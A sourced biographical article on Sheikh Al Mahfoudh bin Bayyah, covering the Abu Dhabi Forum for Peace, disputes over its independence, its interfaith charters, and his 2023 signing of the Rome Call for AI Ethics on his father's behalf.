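# Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah: Career, Interreligious Diplomacy and the Rome Call for AI Ethics

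## His background and the Forum he runs

Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah is the secretary-general of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a body in the United Arab Emirates that brings Muslim jurists together with clergy of other faiths and government officials. His father, the Mauritanian jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah, founded the Forum and presides over it. Outside the UAE, Al Mahfoudh is best known as an interreligious diplomat. People who follow AI policy are more likely to know his name from a ceremony at the Vatican in January 2023, where Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles. Most public information about him comes from short biographies by event organisers and from WAM, the UAE's state news agency.

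### Father and son

The father and son are easy to confuse because the son's whole name, "al-Mahfoudh bin Bayyah", also appears within his father's. "Bin" means "son of", and the father's full name is Abdallah bin al-Sheikh al-Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, as given in the Abu Dhabi daily Al Ittihad's *Abdallah bin Bayyah and the US Chargé d'Affaires Discuss Strengthening Partnership* (2026). The Mahfoudh in that name is the son's grandfather, an eminent scholar and head of a conference of Mauritanian scholars, according to Connect2Dialogue's *His Excellency Shaykh ‘Abdallah Bin Bayyah*. Spellings also vary. The son is "Al Mahfouz" in Gulf Today's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace participates in Vatican meet* (2025) and "Al Mahfoudh" in most other English texts, while the father's first name appears as Abdallah, Abdullah or ‘Abdullāh.

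Al Mahfoudh is the son of Abdallah bin Bayyah. Ed Husain, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, introduced him as such when hosting him at a roundtable, *Iran's Government, Arab Neighbors, and the Future of the Middle East*. Husain spoke first about the father, whom he called a mentor to himself and to tens of thousands of Muslim scholars.

The father's career is well documented and should be kept separate from the son's. Abdallah bin Bayyah was born in eastern Mauritania in 1935, studied at the country's traditional religious schools and then read law in Tunisia, according to *Shaykh Dr. Abdallah Bin Bayyah*, a profile by Religions for Peace, an interfaith organisation he helps to lead. He held senior ministerial posts in Mauritania in the 1970s, including deputy prime minister, until a military coup ended his political career in 1978. He later taught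 jurisprudence for many years in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and now chairs the UAE Fatwa Council, the state body that issues Islamic legal opinions.

No reliable source gives the son's education or the date on which he became secretary-general.

### What one biography claims

The fullest account of Al Mahfoudh's career is *Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah*, an undated, two-paragraph speaker's biography from the Bradford Literature Festival in England. The festival says he worked under the UAE's foreign minister for ten years and was instrumental in the Forum's main programmes, including the Marrakesh Declaration on religious minorities. It also says he was in the first group of religious leaders to meet President George W. Bush at the White House after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and played a "pivotal role" in the formative years of Zaytuna College, a Muslim liberal arts college in California.

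None of the early claims has been independently confirmed. The Bush meeting should be the easiest to check, but no guest list or press report from the time that names him has come to light. The Zaytuna claim has some circumstantial support. Hamza Yusuf, the college's president, was also the Forum's vice-president, according to his World Economic Forum profile, *H.H. Shaykh Hamza Yusuf Hanson*. He is also a long-time student of Abdallah bin Bayyah. The family and the college were plainly close, which makes it plausible that the son helped, but it is unclear what he did.

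The biography's description of ten years of work "under" the foreign minister is also ambiguous. The minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Forum's patron, so the phrase could mean either a post in the ministry or work at the Forum. Because the biography is undated, it is unclear which ten years it covers.

The Marrakesh Declaration dates from January 2016, and the Forum's secretary-general that year was Mohammed Matar Al Kaabi, not Al Mahfoudh. The National's *'Fear of Islam' to be addressed at Abu Dhabi peace forum* reports that Al Kaabi spoke at the opening of the 2016 conference. He still held the office at the fourth conference, according to Zawya's *Forum for Promoting Peace in Muslim Societies opens*. If Al Mahfoudh was instrumental in the Declaration, it was in an earlier role that the festival does not specify.

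Al Bayan, a Dubai daily, called him "His Excellency the Ambassador" in *Secretary-General of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace* (2026), a WAM report of September 2 that also named him general coordinator of an African peace conference. The paper used the same title in an October 18, 2026 report on an interfaith meeting linked to the G20. In November, Sky News Arabia's *The UAE Presents Its Global Vision for Peace* (2026), which reported his remarks in Prague, introduced him as Sheikh and secretary-general. It is not established which state gave him the rank of ambassador, or for what post.

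Accounts of his father's family do not fill this gap. Usaama al-Azami, a scholar of Islamic political thought, writes in *‘Abdullāh bin Bayyah and the Arab Revolutions* (about 2019) that Abdallah bin Bayyah's eldest son had been a minister in Mauritania and later its ambassador to Saudi Arabia, and that a son was ambassador to Oman in early 2019, but he gives no name. An opinion article, TRT World's *The doublespeak of Hamza Yusuf and Abdullah Bin Bayyah* (2018), names a son, Sheikhna bin Bayyah, who managed his father's communications and whose biography at that year's conference described him as a politician. It is unknown whether any of these descriptions fits Al Mahfoudh, and a diplomatic career for the Emirates would be quite different from one for Mauritania. The Mauritanian posts do not belong in his biography unless a source links them to him.

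### The Forum

The Forum opened in Abu Dhabi in March 2014 as the Forum for Promoting Peace in Muslim Societies. More than 250 scholars, academics and other public figures attended, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Forum for Promoting Peace in Muslim Societies opens in Abu Dhabi* (2014). The ministry described the Forum as Abdallah bin Bayyah's idea and as the first worldwide gathering of scholars to form a united front against extremist ideologies, sectarianism and terrorism. In his keynote, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed counted peace and the preservation of human life among the chief purposes of Islamic law and blamed sectarian wars partly on the absence of a rational voice, according to the ministry's *H.H. Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed opens "Promoting Peace in Muslim Societies" Forum* (2014).

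The Forum aimed to answer extremists from within Islamic law. Militant groups justify violence by citing scripture and a supposed duty to restore the caliphate, a single state over all Muslims. Abdallah bin Bayyah specialises in the theory of how jurists derive rulings from scripture, so he can dispute the militants' derivations without appealing to outside values. *The globalisation of war and the universality of peace*, an Ahram Online article about one of the Forum's later conferences, contains an argument of this kind. The argument is that when the Negus, the king of Abyssinia, converted to Islam in the Prophet's lifetime, the Prophet left him on his throne and did not order him to emigrate. A Muslim king could therefore rule a separate country with the Prophet's consent, so killing for the sake of a caliphate has no legal justification. This argument uses only precedents that militants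 would also have to accept.

Annual conferences followed, and they grew. At the fourth, over 700 Arab and Muslim scholars and participants from other religions discussed the mutual fears between Muslims and the societies around them.

The Forum later changed its name, probably between 2021 and late 2022. The ministry used the original name for the eighth gathering in *Sheikh Nahyan bin Mubarak opens 8th Forum for Promoting Peace in Muslim Communities* (2021). Ahram Online's article, which dates from late 2022 judging by the current events it mentions, uses "Abu Dhabi Peace Forum". Both names are still in use, and the World Economic Forum's profile, *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace*, has the new one in its title and the old one in its text. Nothing suggests that a different body took over, and the president and patron stayed the same.

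A board of trustees sits below the president. Abdullah AlMatouq, an adviser at the court of the Emir of Kuwait, has been a member since 2014, according to Tudor Rose's *Promoting Peaceful Coexistence and Common Citizenship*. The record mainly covers the secretary-general's public duties. Al Kaabi presented the fourth conference's agenda to the press and explained the theme of each earlier one, according to Zawya's *Upcoming Forum will promote modern vision of Islam*. Al Mahfoudh speaks for the Forum abroad and meets officials on its behalf. In June 2026, for instance, he discussed hate speech in Africa with Chaloka Beyani, the UN's special adviser on preventing genocide, as the Dubai daily Emarat Al Youm reported in *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the United Nations Discuss Confronting Hate Speech* (2026). It is unclear how much authority the secretary-general has over the Forum's programme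 or money.

While Al Kaabi was secretary-general, he also chaired the General Authority of Islamic Affairs and Endowments, the government's religious affairs body. His successor is the son of the Forum's president and, according to the Bradford account, had worked under the patron.

### The dispute over its independence

Critics of Abdallah bin Bayyah and the Forum say the institution serves the UAE government and lends religious support to authoritarian rule. Neither of the two main academic critics, al-Azami and David H. Warren, accuses Al Mahfoudh of anything.

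Al-Azami begins his case before the Forum existed. From 2004 Abdallah bin Bayyah was a vice-president of the International Union of Muslim Scholars, a Qatar-based body led by Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian cleric close to the Muslim Brotherhood. The two men split over the Arab uprisings of 2011, which al-Qaradawi vocally supported. Abdallah bin Bayyah told an Egyptian interviewer that the legal tradition was overwhelmingly against rebellion, and that he wanted to study the question further before ruling on it.

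In al-Azami's chronology, the UAE then courted Abdallah bin Bayyah. Its foreign minister visited him at home in February 2013. In July the Egyptian army overthrew an elected Islamist president, and the UAE and other Gulf states pledged $12 billion to the new regime. Later that month Abdallah praised the ruling family in a lecture in the Emirates. On August 14 Egyptian security forces killed at least 817 protesters at Rabaa Square in Cairo, by Human Rights Watch's count, and he made no public comment. On September 7 he resigned from the Union in a courteous letter, explaining that his work for reconciliation required a discourse that did not suit his position there. By November the Forum's web domain had been registered.

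Al-Azami relies partly on silence and timing, which are weak evidence of motive. His stronger evidence is what the Forum did once it was running. It displayed the foreign minister as patron on its website and at its conferences. In 2017, when the UAE and Saudi Arabia blockaded Qatar, the Forum issued a statement condemning Qatar in the name of its presidency. Al-Azami believes the state drafted the text, though he presents this as how it appears, not as a documented fact. Whoever wrote it, the statement is revealing because it is odd for a body founded to reconcile Muslims to take one government's side in a dispute between Muslim states.

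In late 2013, al-Azami writes, Abdallah bin Bayyah began to present calls for justice or human rights as competing with calls for peace. He had argued as early as 2007 that demanding democracy in a region unready for it would lead to mass violence, as it had in Algeria. This suggests that the UAE gave an institution to a jurist of the highest standing who already held such views, rather than paying him to adopt them. Al-Azami concludes that thought which depends on a ruler's patronage in this way cannot become independent of him.

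In *Rivals in the Gulf* (2021), Warren traces Abdallah bin Bayyah's relationship with the Al Nahyan family, the rulers of Abu Dhabi, back to the 1970s, whereas al-Azami says it took off in 2013. Warren's dating makes the events of 2013 look less like a sudden change of sides, but it does not make Abdallah bin Bayyah look any more independent. Warren's essay *Interfaith Dialogue in the United Arab Emirates*, also from 2021, argues that small Gulf states brand themselves much as companies do, so that foreign powers will have a stake in protecting the ruling families against outside threats and demands for democracy at home. A reputation for religious tolerance is part of the brand. The essay does not discuss the Forum by name, but it gives an example of its president's caution. During the fighting between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021, Abdallah bin Bayyah said nothing in public until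 the UAE's foreign minister had called for a ceasefire, and then posted one cryptic sentence.

Religious thinkers have objected too. Jawdat Said, a Syrian writer on Islamic non-violence, turned down the Forum's peace prize in April 2015 in a letter to Abdallah bin Bayyah. Woerner-Powell (2025, *Appendix*) reproduces the letter in translation. A louder public dispute followed the fifth conference, in December 2018. TRT World complained that a country accused of helping to starve Yemen was hosting a conference on peace. TRT is the state broadcaster of Turkey, which was on the other side of the regional contest, so its complaint had its own political context.

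Mustafa Ceric, the former Grand Mufti of Bosnia, gave the fullest reply in *Shaykh Abdallah Bin Bayyah*, an essay on the jurist's own website. Writing as a survivor of genocide, he recalled that every peace initiative he met during and after the Bosnian war came from Christian groups, and that he had struggled to find a credible Muslim one until the Forum invited him in 2014. He defended the right to doubt democracy, citing Socrates on how it can decay into tyranny. He acknowledged the suffering in Yemen, Libya and Syria, but argued that bringing down more Muslim states would not relieve it. He added that Muslims in the West who had never experienced war should be slower to judge.

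Ceric acknowledges the UAE's support for the Forum, thanks its government and wishes that more countries would do the same. He argues that the work is worth doing under such a sponsor, which answers the charge of hypocrisy but not the charge of dependence. A more recent defender, the columnist Ould Abah (2026), writes in *Sheikh Bin Bayyah and the Philosophy of Peace*, published in Al Ittihad, that many non-Muslims have said the Forum's activities cleared up their false impressions of Islam. That may well be true, but al-Azami could accept it without changing his argument, because he thinks a better image abroad is what the UAE wanted from the Forum. No formal reply by the Forum itself has come to light.

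## Diplomacy between religions and governments

In speeches abroad, Al Mahfoudh repeatedly discusses three of the Forum's projects: the Marrakesh Declaration of 2016, the New Alliance of Virtue of 2019 and the concept of inclusive citizenship. The Bradford biography credits him with a large part in the Forum's main programmes, but the public record shows him promoting these three projects far more often than developing them.

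### The Marrakesh Declaration

In January 2016, while the Islamic State was driving Yazidis, Christians and Shia Muslims from their homes in Iraq and Syria, King Mohammed VI of Morocco hosted a three-day conference on religious minorities. His religious affairs ministry organised it with the Forum. AsiaNews' *Muslim leaders sign minority rights charter for Muslim countries* reports that 250 Muslim leaders attended, while the United States Institute of Peace gives a total of over 300, including politicians and activists. *Protections for the Rights of Religious Minorities in Muslim Lands* (2016), published by the rights-monitoring project OURs, reports that fifty senior figures from other religions came as observers.

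The legal problem facing the conference was that traditional Islamic doctrine protected non-Muslims but did not make them equal to Muslims. Petersen and Moftah (2017) explain in *The Marrakesh Declaration* that the doctrine could require equal treatment within each religious category but not between categories. The scholars based their solution on the Charter of Medina, a seventh-century agreement between the Prophet Muhammad and the people of Medina. They described it as a constitutional contract that guaranteed everyone's religious liberty, and declared that its objectives suit the constitutions of Muslim-majority countries today. On this reading, the Prophet's own precedent allows a Muslim state to grant equal citizenship.

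According to a commentary published by Oasis, a foundation that studies relations between Christians and Muslims, reading a modern state into the Medina agreement is an anachronism. The commentary also says that classical jurists did not use the agreement and took as their standard the Pact of Umar, which was far less favourable to non-Muslims. A conservative jurist could therefore reject the Declaration with most of the legal tradition on his side.

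The signatories took on few obligations themselves. They declared their commitment to the principles of the Charter of Medina, including freedom of movement, property ownership, mutual defence and equality before the law. They devoted most of the rest of the text to asking scholars to develop an Islamic jurisprudence of citizenship, schools to review their curricula for material that incites extremism, and politicians to establish a constitutional basis for relations among citizens.

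Petersen and Moftah, who both worked at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, wrote that Muslim leaders had never before in modern history rejected religiously justified persecution so clearly. They noted that the text protects minorities as groups but does not give individuals the right to criticise, change or leave a religion. The organisers had not published the list of signatories, so outsiders could not tell how many conservatives had signed it. Petersen and Moftah judged from the participants' names that most were moderates or liberals.

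Abdallah bin Bayyah gave the keynote speech that framed the discussion. Morocco's religious affairs minister, Ahmed Toufiq, read out the resulting declaration, according to the Mohammed VI Foundation of African Oulema's *The Marrakech Declaration on the Rights of Religious Minorities* (2016). Al Mahfoudh's role is undocumented. When the Forum celebrated the declaration's tenth anniversary in Casablanca in July 2026, the WAM report in Al Bayan included remarks from six people and did not mention him.

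### The New Alliance of Virtue

The second text also covers religions that do not share scripture with Islam. It is modeled on a pact made in Mecca before Muhammad began to preach. In the traditional story, retold in the Oasis commentary, a Meccan notable took a visiting merchant's goods and did not pay the agreed price. Several clans then swore to side with the wronged against the wrongdoer and made the notable return the goods. Muhammad witnessed the pact as a young man and later said he would join it again under Islam.

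The clans were pagans, so their sense of justice did not come from Islamic revelation. The dominant school of Sunni theology holds that acts are good because God commands them, which gives Muslims little basis for sharing moral principles with people who do not accept those commands. The Prophet's approval of a pagan pact gives Muslims scriptural authority for recognising an idea of justice they share with non-Muslims. The Oasis commentary considers this precedent a much better fit for its purpose than the Medina agreement was in 2016.

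The Forum launched the Charter of the New Alliance of Virtue in Abu Dhabi in December 2019, after presenting a draft in Washington the year before. Sikh and Yazidi representatives signed it, which matters because traditional Islamic law classed Yazidis as pagans. Fondazione Mediterraneo (2019) lists Cardinal John Onaiyekan of Nigeria, Rabbi David Rosen and the Egyptian mufti Shawki Allam among the "promoters, signatories and participants", but does not specify their individual roles.

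Signatories promise to live by the Charter's values, including human dignity, tolerance, justice and mercy, and affirm minorities' right to live as full and equal citizens. Gulf News' *Charter of New Alliance of Virtue* describes the aim as turning religious freedom into "necessary ethical commitments and legal obligations". The Forum for Promoting Peace in Muslim Societies' *Charter of the New Alliance of Virtue* has no means of creating such legal obligations. Its only sentence on enforcement is "This Charter will be executed." It does not change the authority of states, and it lets any signatory enter reservations to any article.

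A disagreement over wording shows how the organisers reached consensus. The English text that participants first received stated that "people have the right to choose their beliefs and to practice their faith". The Arabic had only the Quranic phrase that there is no compulsion in faith. Some non-Muslim signatories, including the secretary of the World Evangelical Alliance, welcomed the English wording as a step forward. After some hesitation, the organisers cut that wording to match the Arabic. The final Charter still makes states responsible for protecting religious freedom, but it avoids the question of whether a Muslim may leave Islam.

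In January 2020, Abdallah bin Bayyah gave Pope Francis a copy of the Charter in Rome, according to Columban IRD's *The New Alliance of Virtue*. The Forum therefore had contacts at the Vatican three years before the Rome Call ceremony. It is unclear whether Al Mahfoudh worked on the Charter's text.

### Inclusive citizenship

A photograph from the third project shows Al Mahfoudh with his father at Wiston House in England in March 2019, as well as the Coptic Archbishop Angaelos and Mohamed Elsanousi, who directed an international network of religious peacemakers. The picture appears in a June 2021 report by Wilton Park (2021), a British government agency that hosts diplomatic discussions. It is the strongest independent evidence that Al Mahfoudh took part in any of the three projects, though it shows only that he attended.

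Wilton Park ran six rounds of talks between 2018 and 2021 with the Forum and the Adyan Foundation, a Lebanese interfaith body. British ambassadors and religious leaders had asked for an alternative to the Islamic State's idea of who belongs in a society. The resulting text defines inclusive citizenship as a system of policies, laws and behaviour that gives everyone an effective part in public life and makes room for their cultural differences. On this view, equal legal status is not enough, because a group can have the same rights on paper and still live in isolation. The text's 18 recommendations include removing all discrimination from laws, teaching fairly about other religions in schools, and setting up national councils for living together.

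The text goes further than the 2019 Charter on individual belief. It affirms each person's right to choose the beliefs they think appropriate, and a footnote quotes the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that includes the freedom to change religion. But nobody signed the text, and Wilton Park records that there was "no agreement on this as a final Charter" and that the document does not formally represent the participants' views. Wilton Park does not explain what they disagreed about, so attributing the disagreement to the passage about belief would be a guess.

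The Forum took up the idea at its December 2021 assembly in Dubai, where Abdallah bin Bayyah said he hoped to issue an "Abu Dhabi Declaration of Inclusive Citizenship", according to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (IIFA). Thomas Schirrmacher (2021), an evangelical leader who spoke there, wrote that the audience included grand muftis or religion ministers from around 40 Islamic countries. He told them that equal citizenship has roots in faith and is not a secular idea imposed on believers. Al Mahfoudh now cites the Abu Dhabi Declaration alongside the two earlier texts. It is unclear who signed it or how closely it follows the Wilton Park draft.

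### The African conference

Al Mahfoudh is the general coordinator of the African Conference for the Promotion of Peace, which he describes as a Mauritanian-Emirati partnership for Africa. The conference meets in Nouakchott, Mauritania, and brings together about 1,000 people a year from across the continent. Its purpose is to help religious scholars and traditional leaders prevent conflicts and reconcile the opposing sides.

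He explained the thinking behind it in a speech at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa on September 2, 2026, according to a WAM report carried by Al Bayan. He said peace begins before a war, "with words, wisdom, justice and trust", and he wanted Africa to prevent wars instead of managing them. He said solutions should come from within the continent, with support from outside partners. He proposed formal cooperation between the African Union, the conference and the Forum, and invited the Union's leaders to the next meeting in Nouakchott. WAM's report does not mention a reply.

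The following month he said the conference had strengthened cooperation between governments and traditional peacemakers and supported education, livelihoods and young people's participation. The reports of his speeches include no examples of disputes the conference settled or schools it helped.

### Speeches and meetings in 2025 and 2026

Al Mahfoudh made his boldest claim in June 2025 at a summit at the Pontifical Urbaniana University in Rome. According to Gulf Today, he said that one of the Forum's greatest achievements of the past decade was "removing religion from the equation of violence". The Forum has given Muslims arguments against religious violence, but the violence has continued. In November 2024 USIP counted over 150 Islamic State attacks in Iraq and Syria that year, and in Addis Ababa Al Mahfoudh was still asking for help against extremism.

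His June 2026 meeting in New York with Chaloka Beyani, the UN adviser on preventing genocide, was more practical. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh gave Beyani the final report of a "London Dialogue", part of an initiative called U3 that promotes talks before tensions turn violent. According to Emarat Al Youm, the two sides agreed to begin technical consultations on early warning, hate speech and training for religious and community leaders. This is a modest result, but it can be checked later by whether a joint programme follows.

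At the G20 Interfaith Forum in Salt Lake City in October, he talked about hunger. He recalled meeting a herder in Mauritania who was hurrying to sell his animals because he feared the rains would fail. He argued that people in that position cannot wait for the development goals governments have set for 2030, and that even limited money helps if it arrives in time. He proposed that, in solidarity with the hungry, G20 leaders fast for one day during their summit while religious leaders pray for them to act wisely. According to Al Bayan, he also called in passing for ethical guidance of AI.

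The shared idea in New York, Addis Ababa and Salt Lake City was that religious leaders can connect communities with governments and international bodies, warn of trouble early and help aid reach the right people. This is plausible, since clergy often live in places that officials seldom visit, but it depends on which leaders are chosen. Petersen and Moftah warned in 2017 that relying on imams, sheikhs and scholars means relying almost entirely on men, and they wanted teachers, academics and heads of charities included.

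He also consistently appeals to human dignity. In Salt Lake City he asked religious leaders to reject collective blame and respect the lives of all civilians. But in the reports from Rome, Addis Ababa and Salt Lake City, he does not accuse any government of violating that dignity. He has reason to be careful, because his diplomacy depends on access and the UAE's foreign minister is the patron of his organisation.

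He praises the UAE just as regularly. In Addis Ababa he called the country a partner in African peacemaking. Sky News Arabia reported that in Prague in November 2026 he presented it as a leading model of tolerance that drew on the legacy of its founder, Sheikh Zayed. Most of the other accounts come from WAM, a state news agency, which might well select such passages and drop the rest. But Al Mahfoudh uses the same framing under his own name. His article in Al Ittihad of September 20, 2026, written for the International Day of Peace, is titled "Values to Save the World: An Emirati Vision for Investing in Peace". He opens it by calling the day a chance to think about how to build a safer and more just world.

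### Evidence of effects

Speakers in Casablanca made the best case for the Forum's diplomacy. Abdallah bin Bayyah said that the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which represents Muslim-majority states, had included the Marrakesh principles in the final communiqué of its 2016 Istanbul summit, and that universities had taught the Declaration. Bob Roberts, an American pastor, said that initiatives inspired by the Declaration had helped his Multi-Faith Neighbors Network expand to 25 US cities and 15 countries. Abdallah bin Bayyah said the work would never have happened without the support of the UAE's leaders.

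Petersen and Moftah described an early pilot project, partly funded by the American organisation Freedom House, to put the Declaration into practice in Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Sudan and Tunisia. In northern Nigeria, sixty Christian and Muslim leaders, both women and men, attended a workshop on the Declaration and asked for a second.

Most of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the project. Roberts helped to promote the 2019 Charter, and Elsanousi, whose network ran the Nigerian workshop, sits on the Forum's board. The evidence is also more about meetings, training and citations than about changes in how states treat minorities. Susan Hayward of USIP, who attended the 2016 conference, considered the Declaration a powerful resource for people arguing for minority rights within Islam. She wrote that its real test would be whether it could grow from an elite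 enterprise into a broad movement for social, legal and political change.

Nobody has shown that it passed. The lack of visible results in conflict prevention may be excusable, because religious ideas spread slowly and a conflict that never started leaves no trace. But laws and textbooks are public and easy to check. The Casablanca ceremony ended with a call to move from publicising the Declaration to applying it, starting with school curricula. The signatories had already asked for a review of curricula in 2016, but Al Bayan's report of the anniversary names no country that has carried one out.

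## The Vatican signing of January 2023

On January 10, 2023, Al Mahfoudh signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican, alongside an archbishop and a rabbi. He signed on behalf of his father, whom the Vatican had announced as the signatory. Several later accounts still name his father as the signatory.

### The Rome Call

The Rome Call began with conversations between Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who then led the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican body on the ethics of human life. Tridente (2023), in *Abrahamic religions in favor of human-centered technology*, quotes Paglia as recalling that Smith felt the company needed a kind of "soul supplement". Paglia held that engineers' solutions always have ethical implications, and that everyone involved in producing a device should take responsibility for them.

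The finished text is dated February 28, 2020. *Il dialogo interreligioso alla prova dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Ciucci, 2026) lists its signatories as Paglia; Smith; John Kelly III, a vice-president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, then Italy's innovation minister. Andrea Ciucci is secretary general of the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit that Pope Francis set up in April 2021 and which promotes the Call. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) reported that European Union officials signed too. Ciucci lists none, and Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan friar who is the foundation's scientific director, recalls only that the president of the European Parliament was present, in AEI's *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

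After short passages on ethics, education and rights, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) lists six principles of "algorethics", the promoters' word for building ethical principles into algorithms from the start of their design:

- Transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable, so that people can find out how a system reached a decision.
- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit.
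- Responsibility: the people who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: AI must not create bias or act on it.
- Reliability: AI systems must work dependably.
- Security and privacy: AI systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

Almost any developer could endorse these principles. The Rome Call does not specify how reliable a system must be or how much explanation is enough. It is more specific before the list, where it states that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, proposes a "duty of explanation" under which people could learn the logic behind an automated decision, and calls for new regulation of technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

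The Call is voluntary. The foundation's press release for the 2023 ceremony says that it "binds its signatories to comply with its principles", but the text creates no body to check compliance, sets no penalties and provides no way to expel a signatory. Its sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics.

### How the Forum came into it

The RenAIssance Foundation, the Forum and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's Commission for Interfaith Relations promoted the January 2023 event, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's press release *AI Ethics* (2023).

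Abdallah bin Bayyah had worked with the Academy before. On October 28, 2019, at the Casina Pio IV, the Vatican villa that later hosted the Rome Call ceremony, Christian, Jewish and Muslim representatives issued the *Position Paper of the Abrahamic Monotheistic Religions* (Holy See Press Office, 2019) on the care of dying patients. AsiaNews (2019) lists Abdallah bin Bayyah among the Muslim signatories, and Rabbis Avraham Steinberg and David Rosen as the Jewish ones. According to the Embassy of Israel's *End of Life*, the paper followed a declaration that Steinberg had presented to the Pope after a meeting of a joint committee of the Chief Rabbinate and the Vatican.

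In his speech that day, published as *Cooperate in Goodness and Piety* (2019), Abdallah bin Bayyah thanked the Academy and said he supported "more united stances" among the three religions.

The invitation to sign the Rome Call plausibly grew out of these contacts, but no source says so. Ciucci writes only that "various" unnamed people suggested involving other religions. Rosen is a possible link, though no source credits him with arranging the 2023 event. He signed the 2019 paper and was a promoter of or participant in the Forum's New Alliance of Virtue that December, and Sankibayeva (2023) quotes him in an *AI Ethics* account of the event.

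The Forum does not appear in the record of the Call's other early interfaith work. At a university summit on the Call at Notre Dame, Indiana, in October 2022, the named speakers for the multi-religious session were Paglia, the American imam Feisal Abdul Rauf and Rabbi Yehiel Poupko of Chicago. Madhumita Murgia, a Financial Times journalist who attended the January ceremony, wrote in *The Vatican and the moral conundrums of AI* (2023) that it had been years in the making. It is unclear whether the organisers first planned another date or place. The Forum and the Academy signed a formal agreement only in May 2023, according to LatestLY's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life sign MoU*.

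The three Abrahamic religions had already agreed on the 2019 paper, so Benanti is wrong to call the Rome Call the first document on which they agreed. The 2023 signing was new because of its subject and because technology companies had already signed the same text.

Ciucci also explains how a Muslim jurist and a rabbi could sign a text that came from a Vatican academy. The promoters put the Call on a website separate from the Vatican's to show that the Holy See did not own it. He considers this decisive, because it meant that nobody was asking other religious leaders to sign a Catholic document. The text is also easier for them to sign because it takes its account of human dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and quotes no scripture.

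### The day of the ceremony

Paglia opened the event by welcoming the participants. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Chief Rabbinate's council, said that Judaism blesses human invention but that invention needs moral guidance. He recalled the golem, a clay giant of Jewish folklore that in one version of the story defended a community and then "ran amok", according to Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023).

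Al Mahfoudh spoke on behalf of his father, Abdallah bin Bayyah, who addressed the meeting by video. The press release quotes the father's message at length but does not quote Al Mahfoudh.

Benanti then gave the keynote. He said that algorithms work on numerical values while ethics deals with moral ones, so people must create a language that translates moral values into something a machine can compute. This is the technical aim of algorethics, but the Call does not explain how to achieve it.

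The religious leaders signed after the keynote and went to the Clementine Hall to meet Pope Francis. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023), he warned against uses of AI that discriminate against the weakest. He gave the example of asylum seekers, saying it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm. Tridente notes that some migration offices in Europe were already using algorithms in asylum cases and that digital rights groups had criticised them.

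Accounts differ on the order of the morning's events. Tridente places the audience before the signing, but the Vatican's advance programme and the foundation's press release both place it after.

After the audience, the Call's first signatories renewed their support. ChatGPT had come out weeks earlier, and Smith predicted that AI would "burst into public use" in 2023 as the internet browser had in 1995. He called the technology "too important to be left to the technologists alone". Darío Gil, IBM's research director, said there was no "grand solution". He pointed out that the same kind of software that finds tumours can also power harmful facial recognition.

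The afternoon speakers came from religious and secular backgrounds and included the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio, the physicist Mario Rasetti, the philosopher Sebastiano Maffettone and the Israeli law professor Aviad Hacohen. Hacohen retold the story of the Tower of Babel, in which the builders cared more about the tower than about the workers. Hamza Yusuf of Zaytuna College discussed Plato's story of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. According to Sankibayeva, he drew on an Islamic legal principle that one must consider an action's future consequences.

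The day ended with the reading of a joint declaration. Paglia then announced that leaders of Eastern religions would sign the Call in Japan that July. They signed it in Hiroshima, a year later than planned.

### Who signed

The Holy See Press Office announced on January 7 that Abdallah bin Bayyah would attend and sign, but Al Mahfoudh signed instead. Catholic News Service names him among the new signatories, and its photo caption shows him with Paglia and Weisz after the signing. Murgia, who watched the signing, wrote that Al Mahfoudh represented his father in person. The *Mission Report* (2024) of the RenAIssance Foundation, an organiser of the event, also counts him among the three signatories, "representing Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah".

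Other sources name the father. The Pope's printed address greets "Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah", and the news site Periódico Avenida (2023) reported that he signed. Tridente's article names the father in the text, under a photograph of the Pope greeting the son. The speechwriters and reporters were probably working from the advance programme. Ciucci still named the father in 2026, although his own foundation's report had named the son, so he was probably naming the person on whose behalf Al Mahfoudh had signed.

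The commitment was therefore the father's, or that of the Forum he presides over. Ciucci supports both readings, because he calls the Forum a signatory elsewhere in the same article. The difference matters less for the Forum's work than for Al Mahfoudh's biography, because the signature is evidence that his father trusted him to act for the institution, but not of his own views on AI. A British handbook on AI by the Faraday Institute (2024) also distinguishes between the two men, crediting the father with the Vatican speech and thanking the son separately as secretary-general.

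Three officials endorsed the Call, each with considerable standing in his own community, so headlines saying that "the three Abrahamic religions" signed it can mislead. Islam has no central authority that could sign on its behalf, and although Abdallah bin Bayyah also chairs the UAE Fatwa Council, there is no evidence that the Council adopted the Call. On the Catholic side, Benanti says "the first signature was the Catholic Church", while Ciucci insists that the Call is not a document of the Holy See.

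### Abdallah bin Bayyah's argument from harm

The father began his message by defending technology. He said that religions seek human happiness in this world as well as the next, and that Islam therefore encourages people to keep increasing their religious and worldly knowledge. Ciucci quotes him as adding that religion had been "a stimulus that motivated creativity and achievement".

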